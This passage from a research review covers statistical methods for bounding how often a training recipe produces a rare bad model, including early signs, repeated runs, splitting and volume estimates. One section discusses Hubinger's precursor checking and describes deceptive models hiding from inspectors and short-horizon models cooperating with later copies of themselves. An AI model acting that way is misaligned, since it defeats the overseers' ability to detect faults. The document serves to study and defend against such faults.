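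Juneja and colleagues found separate basins on two other tasks. In one, models judged whether two questions meant the same thing. The basins differed little on unfamiliar pairs, with average F1 scores, which penalize both missed and false matches, of 0.436 and 0.424. In the other task, models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Of the 48 models, 47 shared a basin, and the one outside it scored best on unfamiliar sentences, so an unusual run is not necessarily a bad one.

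The researchers also tracked the question-matching models during fine-tuning. Some models near the edge of the shortcut group moved towards the other group, but those near the centre became more firmly separated from the other group, so more training would not have moved them out of the shortcut group. These results suggest that a developer could identify some shortcut models before fine-tuning ended, although the researchers did not measure how many such a check would miss.

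These basins do not appear with every training recipe. Runs of RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, formed no clear groups and did much better on the word-overlap category. The groups also largely disappeared when the researchers trained BERT's new output layer by itself before fine-tuning the whole network.

Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths connecting the basins, along which the loss for familiar pairs stayed nearly constant. Models along these paths did badly on the word-overlap category. The low-loss region seems to contain many models that use the shortcut, even though most runs ended in the larger basin.

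### Joining the layers of two models

Loss barriers don't show where inside the network two models differ. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) examined the same BERT models by stitching, which feeds the output of one model's first layers into the remaining layers of another. If the two models represent sentences similarly, the combined model should still work.

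Brown and colleagues took the ten models with the highest word-overlap scores and the ten with the lowest, and stitched every pair without a translation layer between them. When they joined two models in the early layers, accuracy on familiar sentence pairs hardly fell. When they joined them more than three quarters of the way up, pairs from different groups lost a lot of accuracy, while pairs from the same group lost almost none. A statistical comparison of the layers' outputs also found the difference at that depth.

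This supports the idea that the two groups process sentences differently, and it doesn't rely on straight lines through weight space. But because the models are the same, it doesn't independently confirm that other training recipes have such groups. Brown and colleagues also chose only the models at the extremes of the test that an early sign would need to replace. They did not try to sort the other 80 models, so the method's miss rate on an unselected set of runs is unknown.

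### Behaviour that settles late

The BERT experiments began with a pretrained network. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, followed small transformers from scratch on the task of turning statements into questions, and found that behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can stay unsettled for most of a run. They tested each model every 2,000 steps over 300,000 steps and measured its instability by the average change in accuracy from one test to the next:

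TV = (1/|T|) × Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

Here |T| is the number of tests and Accₜ is the accuracy on unfamiliar questions at test t. A run whose accuracy stays at 0% or 100% has a TV of zero. One whose accuracy switches between 20% and 80% at every test has a TV of 0.6.

All the runs learned the familiar questions perfectly and kept that accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the stable runs ended at either 0%, having settled on the first-auxiliary rule, or 100%, having settled on the grammatical one. Other runs swung between the rules, some even late in training when the learning rate had become small. The final behaviour of these runs depends partly on when the developer stops training.

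The training data affected how often this happened. Qin and colleagues had the models copy mixtures of statements with a clause in the middle, which favour the grammatical rule, and statements with clauses only at the end, which favour the first-auxiliary rule. They trained 50 seeds on each mixture. When nearly all the statements were of one kind, more runs were stable, and most of these followed the same rule. When 10% of the statements had clauses only at the end, more runs were unstable, and the stable ones split between 0% and 100%.

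As the training data became more varied, stability fell and then recovered. When all the copied statements had a clause in the middle but used fewer than five sentence structures, training was stable, but the models only handled structures close to those they had seen. With 5 to 20 structures, many runs were unstable. With 50 or more, runs reliably settled on the grammatical rule. Adding a little variety to a narrow dataset could therefore make the outcome harder to predict.

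In the original version of the task, every run scored 0% on unfamiliar questions when the training loss levelled off, and the runs diverged only afterwards. A developer who tested them when the loss levelled off, even with the right questions, would have found no difference between the runs that later learned the grammatical rule and those that never did.

Li and colleagues found something similar in the parentheses task. Models that learned the equal-count rule could settle on it by the time they mastered the ordinary strings, but those that learned nesting often settled on it long afterwards. By the researchers' criterion, only 53% of the models settled on either rule.

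These results don't necessarily conflict with the sensitivity experiments, in which the runs separated almost at once. Kwok and colleagues measured barriers between finished models, while Qin and colleagues measured accuracy during training, so two runs could already be heading for different basins while following the same rule. If so, a developer might find an early difference in the weights or internal outputs that predicts the later behaviour. Researchers could test this by branching runs at several points in the question task and recording which rule each branch eventually learned.

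### Predicting a rule from attention

Li and colleagues looked for such a difference inside finished models. They wanted to predict how a model would treat unfamiliar inputs by examining it only on familiar ones. They studied which positions each attention head attends to at the end of a string of parentheses.

Some positions in a string break the nesting rule, such as the third symbol of `())(`. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if its attention separated such positions from all the others in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds. A model with such a head has some internal record of nesting, but may not use it.

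The pattern was a good but incomplete predictor of which rule a model followed. Among 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule more often than not on unfamiliar strings, but only 68% of the models that followed the nesting rule had such a head. In the question task, the researchers checked 79 models for heads that concentrated on the main verb's auxiliary. Of the models with such a head, 76% followed the grammatical rule, and 85% of the models that followed that rule had one.

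For a safety check, these percentages need to become miss rates, and the miss rate depends on which rule is harmful. If nesting is the harmful rule, the developer rejects models with a hierarchical head and misses the 32% of bad models that don't have one. If equal count is the harmful rule, the developer rejects models without such a head, and misses the few equal-count models that have one. The table assumes that half of the models in each task follow each rule:

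| Task | Bad models missed if the structural rule is harmful | Bad models missed if the simpler rule is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Parentheses (nesting or equal count) | 32% | about 3% |
| Questions (main auxiliary or first auxiliary) | 15% | about 27% |

The 3% would correspond to only two or three missed models out of 90, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. The check would also reject 32% of the good models. The percentages describe the same models in which Li and colleagues studied the pattern, so they may make the check look somewhat better than it is, although Li and colleagues also report that attention statistics can predict the rules of held-out models.

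Next, Li and colleagues tested whether the attention patterns caused the behaviour. They forced every head to attend equally to all earlier symbols and measured how the models then treated unfamiliar strings. Some hierarchical heads always attend more to the positions that break the rule, and models with these heads became worse at nesting, as expected. A more common type switches between the two kinds of position depending on how the string ends. Models with this type became better at nesting, so the attention pattern had hindered the nesting rule even though it predicted that models would follow it. In the question task, removing the attention pattern had essentially no effect on behaviour.

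A sign can help predict a bad outcome without causing it. But a developer who trains a model not to show the sign may achieve nothing or make the outcome worse. If nesting were the harmful rule, for example, suppressing the more common type of head could strengthen nesting while removing the warning.

The same experiment shows that a model's behaviour on familiar data can be a misleading guide to its internals. Flattening the attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. A quarter of the switching-type heads also favoured different positions on unfamiliar strings than on familiar ones. Li and colleagues suggest that models have backup mechanisms that compensate for a missing part on familiar inputs but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

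Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 judged unfamiliar strings by the first symbol alone, answering "true" if it was an opening parenthesis. The ordinary test would not reveal this. The rule gives the wrong answer for about half of the familiar strings labeled false, so the models must have used something else on those. Li and colleagues think that the rule is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. Many other one-layer models seemed to pass through the same phase and then leave it, so a developer who watched for the rule during training would get false alarms.

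These results come from tiny models with two known rules. Li and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to larger models, where individual attention heads matter less and nobody has a list of the rules a model might have learned.

### Checking for a precursor

Some faults may be easier to catch by looking for a property that has to develop first, which Hubinger calls precursor checking in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. His main example is deception. A deceptive model may actively hide from an inspector, so he suggests looking for an earlier and simpler property that deception requires, such as the ability to plan far ahead. A model that only plans a short way ahead may have no reason to behave well now in order to do something else later.

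Hubinger's scheme is appealing largely because of its timing. Developers would use tools that work on non-deceptive models to keep the precursor absent throughout training. If they succeed, the model never becomes deceptive, so they never need tools that work on deceptive models.

The argument works only if the precursor is truly necessary. Let C be the event that a run develops the precursor. The tail probability then splits into two parts:

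p = Pr[bad, with C] + Pr[bad, without C]

The first part can't exceed Pr[C]. If the precursor C is necessary for a bad run, the second part is zero, so p ≤ Pr[C], and a developer can bound the probability of a bad run without ever recognising one. If some runs can turn bad without the precursor, even a perfect check won't remove the second part. Suppose that 2% of runs develop the precursor, that the check misses 5% of these, and that another 0.5% of runs turn bad without it. Up to 0.1% of runs could then turn bad after the check misses the precursor, for a total of up to 0.6%. A perfect check would reduce this only to 0.5%.

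Hubinger recognises this weakness and points out a gap in his own example. A model that plans only a short way ahead might cooperate with later versions of itself, and together they could act like a model that plans much further ahead.

Of the parentheses models that followed the nesting rule, 32% had no head that met the definition of a hierarchical head, so they skipped what might seem a necessary precursor. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a transformer can balance parentheses with completely uniform attention. Having more than one layer is more likely to be necessary, since none of the 90 one-layer models learned nesting. But 90 failures of one architecture on one dataset don't prove that a one-layer model can't learn it.

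Researchers could make a stronger case that the precursor is necessary by showing how it produces the fault and why no other mechanism could. Baherwani and colleagues did part of this with the number sequence. Their experiment is evidence that certain attention patterns can produce the ability, but it doesn't show that the ability requires them.

### What an early sign has to show

An early sign can support a bound on p only if its miss rate has been measured, meaning the share of bad runs in which the sign doesn't appear. A strong correlation is not enough. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 runs are bad, and that a sign appears in 5 of the bad runs and 5 of the good ones. The correlation is strong, since bad runs are about 100 times as likely as good ones to show the sign. But if the developer discards every run with the sign, 5 of the remaining 990 are bad, so the risk has only fallen from 1% to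 about 0.5%.

The miss rate plays the same role as m, the chance that a bad model passes a test. Measuring it requires bad runs, which a careful recipe rarely produces. To show with 95% confidence that a sign misses fewer than 10% of bad runs, researchers would need to find it in 29 out of 29 bad runs. If 1% of runs are bad, collecting 29 would take about 2,900 runs on average. Researchers would also have to define the sign before looking at the outcomes, as with the unusual maze agents.

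One way around the shortage is to change the recipe so that bad runs become common, much as Qin and colleagues did by mixing their training data. Researchers could then measure the miss rate with fewer runs and apply it to the original recipe. But bad runs might arise differently under the changed recipe. If most of them develop the fault in a way that shows the sign, while the rare bad runs of the original recipe develop it in a way that doesn't, the measured miss rate will be far too low. Researchers therefore still need some bad runs from the original recipe as a check. Finding them would take less compute if the sign appeared early enough, because researchers could stop most of the other runs before the end.

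## Bounding bad runs by repeating the training

The most direct way to bound p, the probability that a training recipe produces a bad run, is to run the recipe many times and count the bad models. Suppose a developer trains n models independently and none of them is bad. The chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

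Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. A recipe with a higher p would have produced at least one bad run more than 95% of the time. (This doesn't mean that p has a 95% chance of being below the limit. That chance also depends on how plausible different values of p were beforehand.)

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on p | Chance of missing a 1-in-512 fault |
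|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 26% | 98% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 14% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | practically zero |

After 100 clean runs, p could still be nearly 3%, and lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. One clean run therefore gives a developer some information about that model but almost none about how often the training recipe produces bad ones.

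The last column uses the rate of Agent-439, the one maze agent in 512 with its particular preference. A developer would have a 98% chance of missing a fault that rare in ten runs, and would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The rate is very uncertain. For one case in 512 runs, the usual exact 95% interval is 0.005% to 1.1%, or about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. That interval is valid only if the researchers named the property in advance, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek found theirs by searching the results.

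The 3/n limit also assumes that the developer recognises every bad model. If the tests miss a fraction m of bad models, then n passes only limit the probability of a *detectable* bad run, p × (1 − m), so

p ≤ 3 / (n × (1 − m))

If the tests miss 90% of faulty runs (m = 90%), 30,000 passes give a limit of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the tests can't detect the fault at all, no number of runs gives a limit, and a limit would be most useful for these faults.

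A developer can also invalidate the limit by starting again after a failure. Suppose a recipe has p = 1% and the developer wants 299 clean runs in a row, enough for a limit of 1%. Each attempt has about a 5% chance of success. If the developer makes a small change after each failure and restarts the count, and none of the changes affects p, there is about a 64% chance that one of the first twenty attempts will succeed. The developer has to report the failed attempts too, or the final 299 clean runs will look like much stronger evidence than they are.

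### Three runs of a 35-billion-weight model

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* illustrates how little a few runs can establish. Its three Greek fine-tuning runs, which differed only in their seeds, scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 reasoning questions. The second run fell behind mostly on logic questions, where it scored 35.6 and the others scored 54.0 and 56.2.

The paper's suggestion that roughly one run in three lands about 8 points low is based on three runs, one of them low. With so few runs, the exact 95% interval for the true rate goes from under 1% to about 91%. The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points, and the paper gives its 95% interval as 2.3 to 27.7 points. This second interval assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which is doubtful when two scores are nearly equal and the third is far away.

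Repeating the training was still worthwhile because it showed that the gap between the best and worst seeds was larger than any difference between recipes that the researchers had interpreted. They withdrew five conclusions as a result. They calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest effect reliably, and about 40 for an effect half as large, which exceeded their budget. These numbers are for comparing averages, but showing that fewer than 1% of runs collapse would take 299 runs with no collapses.

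### The cost of repetition

Repeating the training is practical for toy models. At 40 minutes each, 30,000 runs in the simplified maze would take 20,000 GPU-hours, or a little over eight days on 100 GPUs. The same experiment in the original maze would take 500 days on those GPUs.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider such experiments infeasible for frontier models, and a rough calculation supports their view. If a frontier run cost $100 million, for example, establishing a limit of 1% on the rate of bad runs would cost about $30 billion, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 would cost about $3 trillion. Any change to the training recipe would require repeating all the runs.

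Past runs across the industry can't substitute for repeated runs of one recipe. If 50 developers each train one model with a different recipe, and all 50 models are good, the same formula applies to the average of the 50 values of p and puts it below about 6%. (The chance that all the models are good is the product of the 50 values of 1 − p, which is largest, for a given average, when they are all equal.) A new recipe could be much worse than average, particularly if it produces a more capable model than any before it.

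### Runs that share a base model

Developers can save most of the cost by pretraining one base model and repeating only the later stages. Whether these repetitions count as independent runs depends on which recipe the safety claim covers. Independent runs can share anything the recipe fixes, such as the training data, but nothing it leaves to chance. If the recipe includes pretraining, the base model is a product of chance, so runs that start from the same base model are not independent.

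Let q be the probability that a run of the later stages from a particular base model turns out bad. q varies between base models, and p is its average. The chance that n runs from one random base are all clean is the average of (1 − q)^n, which is at least (1 − p)^n. All n runs are therefore more likely to be clean when they share a base than when they are independent, so an upper limit of 3/n on p is too low.

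Treating runs that share a base model as independent can make the estimated limit on p, the probability of a bad run, far too low. Suppose that 1% of base models have a hidden fault that makes every later model bad, and that the rest never do, so p = 1%. A developer pretrains once and then repeats the later stages 1,000 times. There is a 99% chance that all 1,000 models are clean, and a developer who treats them as independent would then conclude that p is below 0.3%. If the 1,000 runs had been independent, the chance that all were clean would have been only 0.004%. To limit the share of faulty bases, the developer has to pretrain many of them. Ten clean bases give a limit of 26%, however many later runs start from each.

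A developer who plans to use only the base model they already have may reasonably care more about q than about p, and 3/n is a valid limit on q. But that limit doesn't apply to the next base model. The Greek runs have the same limitation, because they all started from one pretrained model and varied only the data order and the initial values of the small set of weights that fine-tuning added. Chang and colleagues found that the pretraining run affects which harmful requests a model refuses, which is a reason to expect q to vary between base models.

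### Rare behaviour in one model

Several methods can estimate probabilities too small to measure by counting, but researchers have mostly developed them for a finished model, where the randomness comes from the inputs or the choice of words. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often random inputs make a small transformer produce a particular token, at rates from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of queries to forecast the worst response to a much larger set. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) amplifies the difference between a model before and after safety fine-tuning until failures are common, then extrapolates back to the real model. For 37 of its 41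 targets, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. These methods can make the tests of each model more sensitive, which lowers m. But even a perfect estimate for one model covers only one training run. If that model fails once in a billion queries, the next model from the same recipe might still fail on half of them.

### Extrapolating from the most extreme runs

Counting bad runs uses only whether each run was bad. A developer who also records a score for each run, such as the share H of tasks on which the model does something harmful, can use how quickly high scores become rare to estimate the probability of a score higher than any in the sample.

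Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, provides the formula. For many distributions, the probability of exceeding a score x falls along a straight line on a logarithmic scale once x is high enough:

ln Pr[score ≥ x] = ax + b

The slope a is negative. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest-scoring queries in each sample and extended it to larger numbers of queries. Each query's score was a transformed probability that it produces the harmful behaviour. From 900 queries they forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. They warn that a fit to ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the sample, and that the sample may be too small to reach the extreme tail.

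The same warning is more serious for training runs, because runs can fall into clusters. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models. About 100 have an H of at least 1%, about ten have an H of at least 2%, and each further percentage point makes a score ten times rarer. If a run counts as bad when H is 10% or more, extending the line gives p = 10^−10. But suppose one run in 2,000 learns a different rule and has an H of 50%. There is a 61% chance that the developer's sample contains no such run, in which case the line will look just as straight. The true p is about 1 in 2,000, five million times the estimate.

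No better curve would have helped. If a share π of runs belongs to the second cluster, the probability of exceeding x is

(1 − π) × S₁(x) + π × S₂(x)

where S₁ and S₂ are the probabilities for each cluster. Until a run from the second cluster turns up, the highest scores in the sample all come from the first, and they carry no information about π or S₂. It usually takes about 1/π runs to find one, which is the number that extrapolation was supposed to avoid.

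Extrapolation is more reasonable when a bad run is an extreme version of an ordinary one. The Llama models that Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned all carried out many unsafe instructions, though some carried out more than others. A developer could plausibly estimate from 100 such models how often one would carry out more than 90% of them. Estimating how often a model will pursue a different goal, as Agent-439 did, would be much riskier.

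### Branching the runs that reach a marker

Another way to save runs is to spend more of them on the training histories that are already heading for trouble. *Computing non-equilibrium trajectories by a deep learning approach* (2022) traces this method, called splitting, to an idea of John von Neumann's at Los Alamos. Suppose that every bad run first passes through some recognisable early state, the marker C. Then

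p = Pr[C] × Pr[bad, given C]

Each factor is larger than p and so is easier to measure. If 1% of runs reach the marker and 1% of those turn out bad, p is 1 in 10,000. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Start 1,000 runs. About ten reach the marker.
2. Save each of those ten at the marker and make 100 copies of it.
3. Finish all 1,000 copies, each with new random batches. About ten turn out bad.

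Each copy counts as a hundredth of a run, so ten bad copies from 1,000 original runs give an estimate of 1 in 10,000. This weighting, also described in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007), keeps the copying from inflating the estimate. Finding ten bad runs by plain repetition would take about 100,000 runs. If the marker appears a tenth of the way through training, the developer can stop the other 990 runs there, and the experiment takes about as much computation as 1,000 full runs.

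With several markers, the method can estimate much smaller probabilities. Four in succession, each reached by 10% of the runs that reached the one before, also give 1 in 10,000. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) uses a series of levels like this to estimate how often random inputs make one network fail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to the internal activations of small language models. Both papers study finished models, so their methods don't require copying a training run partway through.

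Splitting a training run helps only if its copies can end differently. Suppose instead that each run's outcome is settled before it reaches the marker, so that all copies of one marked run in 100 turn out bad and all copies of the other 99 turn out good. The overall p is still 1 in 10,000. But 90% of the time, a sample of ten marked runs contains no bad one, and the developer sees 1,000 good copies. If the developer treated those copies as independent, they would get an upper limit of 0.3% for the second factor and 3 in 100,000 for p, which is less than a third of the true value. The other 10% of the time, the estimate is about ten times too high. Splitting is right on average here, but a single experiment nearly always gives the wrong answer.

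Splitting may not work well for image classifiers like Kwok and colleagues', because their basins were settled after the first few passes through the data. A marker that appears later would be too late for splitting, at least for faults that depend on the basin. The transformers that kept switching between two grammatical rules late in training are better suited to splitting, because their final behaviour was still undecided.

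Researchers in other fields have had similar difficulties. *GANISP* (2021), a paper on splitting for physical simulations, explains that copies of a system with built-in randomness separate on their own. But in one simulation of fluid flowing past an obstacle, small random disturbances failed to produce varied rare paths. Training has built-in randomness from its batches, so the copies will end with different weights, but a developer needs to know whether they can differ in the harmful property.

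Splitting also works badly if runs go wrong in one jump, because there is no halfway state to branch from. *Large Deviations and Metastability Analysis for Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (2023) studies processes like SGD whose random steps are occasionally very large. Rare outcomes in such processes tend to come from a few huge steps rather than gradual drift. If training noise behaves like this, a run could look ordinary until shortly before it turned bad.

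Splitting, like precursor checking, misses any run that turns bad without passing through the marker. If the developer finishes the other 990 runs and all of them are clean, the upper limit on the part of p that comes from such runs is about 0.3%, thirty times the 1 in 10,000 measured from the copies. The limit on the total is therefore no better than the one from 1,000 ordinary runs, unless the developer has separate evidence that a run must pass through the marker to turn bad.

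### Reweighting and trajectory sampling

A developer could also change the recipe to make bad runs common, then correct for the change. This is importance sampling, the method that did best in Wu and Hilton's experiments on inputs. If a random draw has probability f under the original recipe and g under the altered one, a bad run with that draw counts as f/g of a run.

This correction is unusable when the change affects many weights. If the altered recipe draws a network's million initial weights from a bell curve that is 1% wider, a typical draw from it is about e^100 times less likely under the original recipe. Nearly every run would contribute almost nothing to the estimate, which would depend on draws too rare ever to appear. A change along a single direction in weight space would need only a mild correction, but the developer would have to know which direction leads to bad runs.

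Physicists who study rare events have a way to avoid such weights, and two papers have brought it to neural networks. Mair, Rose and Garrahan (2022), in *Training neural network ensembles via trajectory sampling*, start with a random walk in weight space, in which each model is the previous one plus random noise. A typical walk of this kind produces useless models. The researchers therefore change the probability of each whole walk, or trajectory, according to the total loss of all the models along it:

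new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−s × total loss)

A larger s favours trajectories with lower loss. To sample from this new distribution, the computer repeatedly proposes a change to part of the trajectory. It always accepts a change that lowers the total loss, and accepts one that raises it by Δ with probability exp(−s × Δ). After many proposals, the trajectory settles into a chain of well-trained models, which then vote on each answer.

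Mair and colleagues tried this on 2,048 images of handwritten digits, and a chain of 32 models reached about 100% accuracy on them. The main obstacle was that the share of accepted proposals falls exponentially as the chain gets longer and the network gets larger. Changing one model at a time largely solved the problem for long chains, but they expect large networks to be harder. In *Minibatch training of neural network ensembles via trajectory sampling*, Mair, Causer and Garrahan (2023) estimated each change in loss from a small batch of examples. This reduced the computation needed for training by a factor of about 100 and allowed them to use the standard set of 60,000 digits.

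This work introduces a new way to train a group of networks and doesn't estimate how often ordinary training goes wrong. The trajectory is a random walk rather than the path of a gradient-descent run, and the sampling favours low loss, not harmful behaviour. No published work seems to apply either splitting or trajectory sampling to bad training runs.

In principle, someone could adapt the method by using a real training run as the trajectory. A proposal would redraw some of the run's random choices, and the computer would favour runs with a higher H. Each proposal would require retraining from the first altered choice onwards. Training is also so sensitive to tiny early changes that altering an early choice may be no better than starting afresh. If a proposal alters only late choices, the harmful behaviour may stay the same. The method would work only if altering some choices in between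 shifted the behaviour slightly, and whether this happens could vary from one fault to another.

### Small models as stand-ins

If a small model costs a ten-thousandth as much to train as the large one, a developer could train 30,000 small models for the price of three large ones. If all the small runs are clean, they bound the small recipe's p at 1 in 10,000. It is hard to infer the large recipe's p from that result, and three clean runs of the large recipe bound its p at only 63%.

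Similar average failure rates at the two sizes don't show that the worst models are similar. If every small model fails on 1% of tasks, while 99% of large models never fail and the other 1% fail on every task, the average failure rate is 1% at both sizes.

To justify the step, researchers would have to count bad runs at several sizes and see how the rate changes. Estimating a rate to within roughly 30% takes about ten bad runs, so for a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs, they would need about 10,000 runs at each size. They would then extend the trend to a size where they can't check it. Such trends can reverse, as the trend in success rate did in Zhao and colleagues' counting task when the networks became wider.

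Researchers might do better to choose a fault that is common enough to count in models of every size they can train, and test whether its rate in small models predicts its rate in larger ones. Repeated success with different faults and architectures would be evidence that the method works in general. It would be weaker evidence that the method works for faults that require abilities the small models lack, because small models would never show those faults, however common they were in large ones.

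Existing studies show how easily a check on typical behaviour can be substituted for a check on the tail. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* measures its 7.7-point range between seeds on one family of models and uses it to judge results from others, and it acknowledges that this is an assumption. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified the maze, the first agent they trained preferred the yellow gem, as agents in the original maze had. That agreement supports using the simple maze to model what most agents do, but it doesn't establish that the original maze would produce an Agent-439, or how often. The researchers also warn that the simple maze may not be varied enough for agents to learn anything general.

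## Estimating how much of the loss landscape is bad

Finding rare bad outcomes by repeated training is expensive because it can take many runs before one occurs. Measuring the loss landscape might make those runs unnecessary. If training tends to end in the low-loss regions that take up the most space, a developer could work out how often runs go wrong from the sizes of the good and bad regions.

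Size here means probability. The volume of a region is the chance that the recipe's random initial weights fall inside it before any training. Let V_good be the volume of all the weights that fit the training data without the harmful property, and V_bad the volume of those that fit equally well but have it. If training lands in each low-loss region with a probability proportional to its volume, then

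p = V_bad / (V_good + V_bad)

Random weights hardly ever fit the data, so V_good and V_bad are both tiny, but p depends only on their ratio. If V_good is 10^−1000 and V_bad is 10^−1004, p is about 1 in 10,000. Showing by repeated training that p is no higher than that would take about 30,000 runs without a bad outcome.

Researchers call this assumption about training the volume hypothesis. They proposed it to explain why typical training runs produce networks that do well on new data. To bound p, however, a developer needs the hypothesis to hold even for regions that training almost never reaches, and needs a way to measure those regions.

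### Finding networks by guesswork

The simplest way to test the hypothesis is to find solutions without gradient descent. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) drew weights at random until a network classified every training example correctly. According to their conference slides, they drew each weight from between −1 and 1, so a solution's chance of being found depended only on its volume. With few training examples, the networks found this way did about as well on test data as networks trained by SGD.

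Chiang and colleagues showed that bad solutions existed in a toy problem with 11 training examples, although ordinary training did not find them. When they added a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on five test examples, SGD found "poisoned" networks, which fit the training data but did poorly on the test examples.

Guessing soon becomes impractical as the number of examples grows. If a random network had an independent 50% chance of getting each label right, fitting 11 examples would take about 2,000 guesses, and fitting 100 would take about 10^30. Real networks need fewer guesses when the labels follow a simple pattern, but the number still rises quickly. The 3/n limit also still applies, because each fitted network is only one draw.

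The result also depends on the architecture. *Neural Redshift* (2024) argues that random weights generalise well in common architectures because they nearly always produce simple functions. The paper reproduced Chiang and colleagues' result with a different loss, but could not reproduce it with an architecture designed not to favour simple functions. Changing the architecture therefore changes V_bad, perhaps by a lot.

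Later random-sampling experiments gave conflicting results. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (ICML 2026) points out that these experiments used different amounts of training data. It uses a method from statistical physics to estimate how much of a binary network's weight space has each combination of training and test accuracy. Networks trained by gradient methods generalised better than random ones that fit the same data, but this advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. This is encouraging for the volume hypothesis because real models train on a lot of data.

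This method is also closer to what a developer needs, because it can estimate volumes far too small to find by guessing. In principle, a developer could estimate V_bad by replacing test accuracy with a measure of the harmful property. But someone would have to make the method work for networks much larger than the ones in the paper.

### A million runs and a million samples

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared whole distributions over functions. In their main experiment, they trained a small network a million times on 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They treated networks as the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 test images, so there were 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions.

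Next they estimated how often each function would appear if its frequency depended only on volume. This is the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of functions you would get by drawing initial weights at random and keeping only those that fit all the training data. Almost no draws would fit, so the researchers instead took a million samples from a Gaussian process, which is a mathematical model of an extremely wide network.

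The two distributions agreed well. A few tens of the 10^30 possible functions accounted for 90% of the runs and 90% of the samples. For these common functions, the probability of appearing in a run and the probability of appearing in a sample usually differed by less than a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for other architectures, for clothing pictures and film reviews, and for several variants of SGD, training at least 10,000 networks in each case.

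The agreement was worse for rare functions. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which made up 99.96% of the Bayesian samples but only 97.70% of the SGD runs, so about 23,000 SGD runs produced functions that never appeared in a million Bayesian samples. If the distributions were identical, the unshared portions would be about the same size, but SGD's was more than 50 times larger. Some of this gap may come from using a Gaussian process in place of the real network, and many of the extra functions may differ from common ones on only an image or two. Still, a method that is wrong about 2% of runs can't yet support a claim that p is below 1 in 10,000.

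Mingard and colleagues calculated a Bayesian probability for functions with many errors and found that it fell roughly exponentially as the number of errors rose. They could not check whether SGD follows the same curve, because it produced such functions too rarely to count. They conjecture that it does, and p is determined by exactly the runs this conjecture covers.

The 100 test images also came from the same source as the training data, so two models that differ only on unfamiliar inputs count as the same function. Repeating the experiment with unfamiliar inputs instead would be a much more relevant test for safety.

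### Measuring the space around one network

Guessing and sampling both work on a whole distribution of networks. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from a single trained network and measure the region around it in which the network behaves almost the same:

1. Choose a random direction in weight space.
2. Move the weights in that direction and find the distance r at which the network's predictions have changed by a set amount. (They use a KL divergence of 0.01.)
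3. Repeat for many directions and combine the distances into a volume.

For a network with N weights, a region extending a distance r in every direction has a volume proportional to r^N, so the third step averages r^N. The researchers also weight each point by how likely the initial distribution is to produce it. They applied the method to a digit classifier with 4,810 weights, an image classifier with 3.4 million, and a Pythia language model with about 31 million. For the language model, they estimated the chance of drawing an equivalent network at random to be about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

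Estimating numbers this small requires great precision. With 31 million weights, an error of one part in a million in r changes r^N by a factor of e^31, or about 30 trillion. To tell whether p is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, a developer would need to know the difference between two such exponents to within 3, or about one part in 100 million of each exponent.

The estimates also tend to be too low, because these regions extend much further in some directions than in others and a random direction nearly always misses the longest ones. Scherlis and Belrose write that the basic estimate is usually "millions of orders of magnitude too small". They improve it by using information that the Adam optimiser already records to sample the flatter directions more often, then correcting for the uneven sampling. The corrected estimates are larger and unlikely to be far too high, but the researchers don't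 know how far below the true volume the estimates still are.

A developer can accept underestimating V_good, because that makes p look higher than it is, but underestimating V_bad makes p look lower than it is. A safety claim therefore needs an upper bound on V_bad, and this method gives something closer to a lower bound.

Scherlis and Belrose found that, as expected, smaller volume went with worse generalisation. They trained a poisoned version of the 3.4-million-weight classifier. Its region was larger than the normal classifier's early in training, but became the smaller of the two after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit, and was still smaller at the end of training.

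However, comparing one bad region with one good region doesn't give V_bad, the total volume of all bad regions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that small regions can dominate if there are many of them. Suppose each bad region is one millionth the size of the only good one. If there are 1,000 bad regions, p is about 0.1%. If there are a million, p is 50%. Measuring one bad region would give the same result in both cases.

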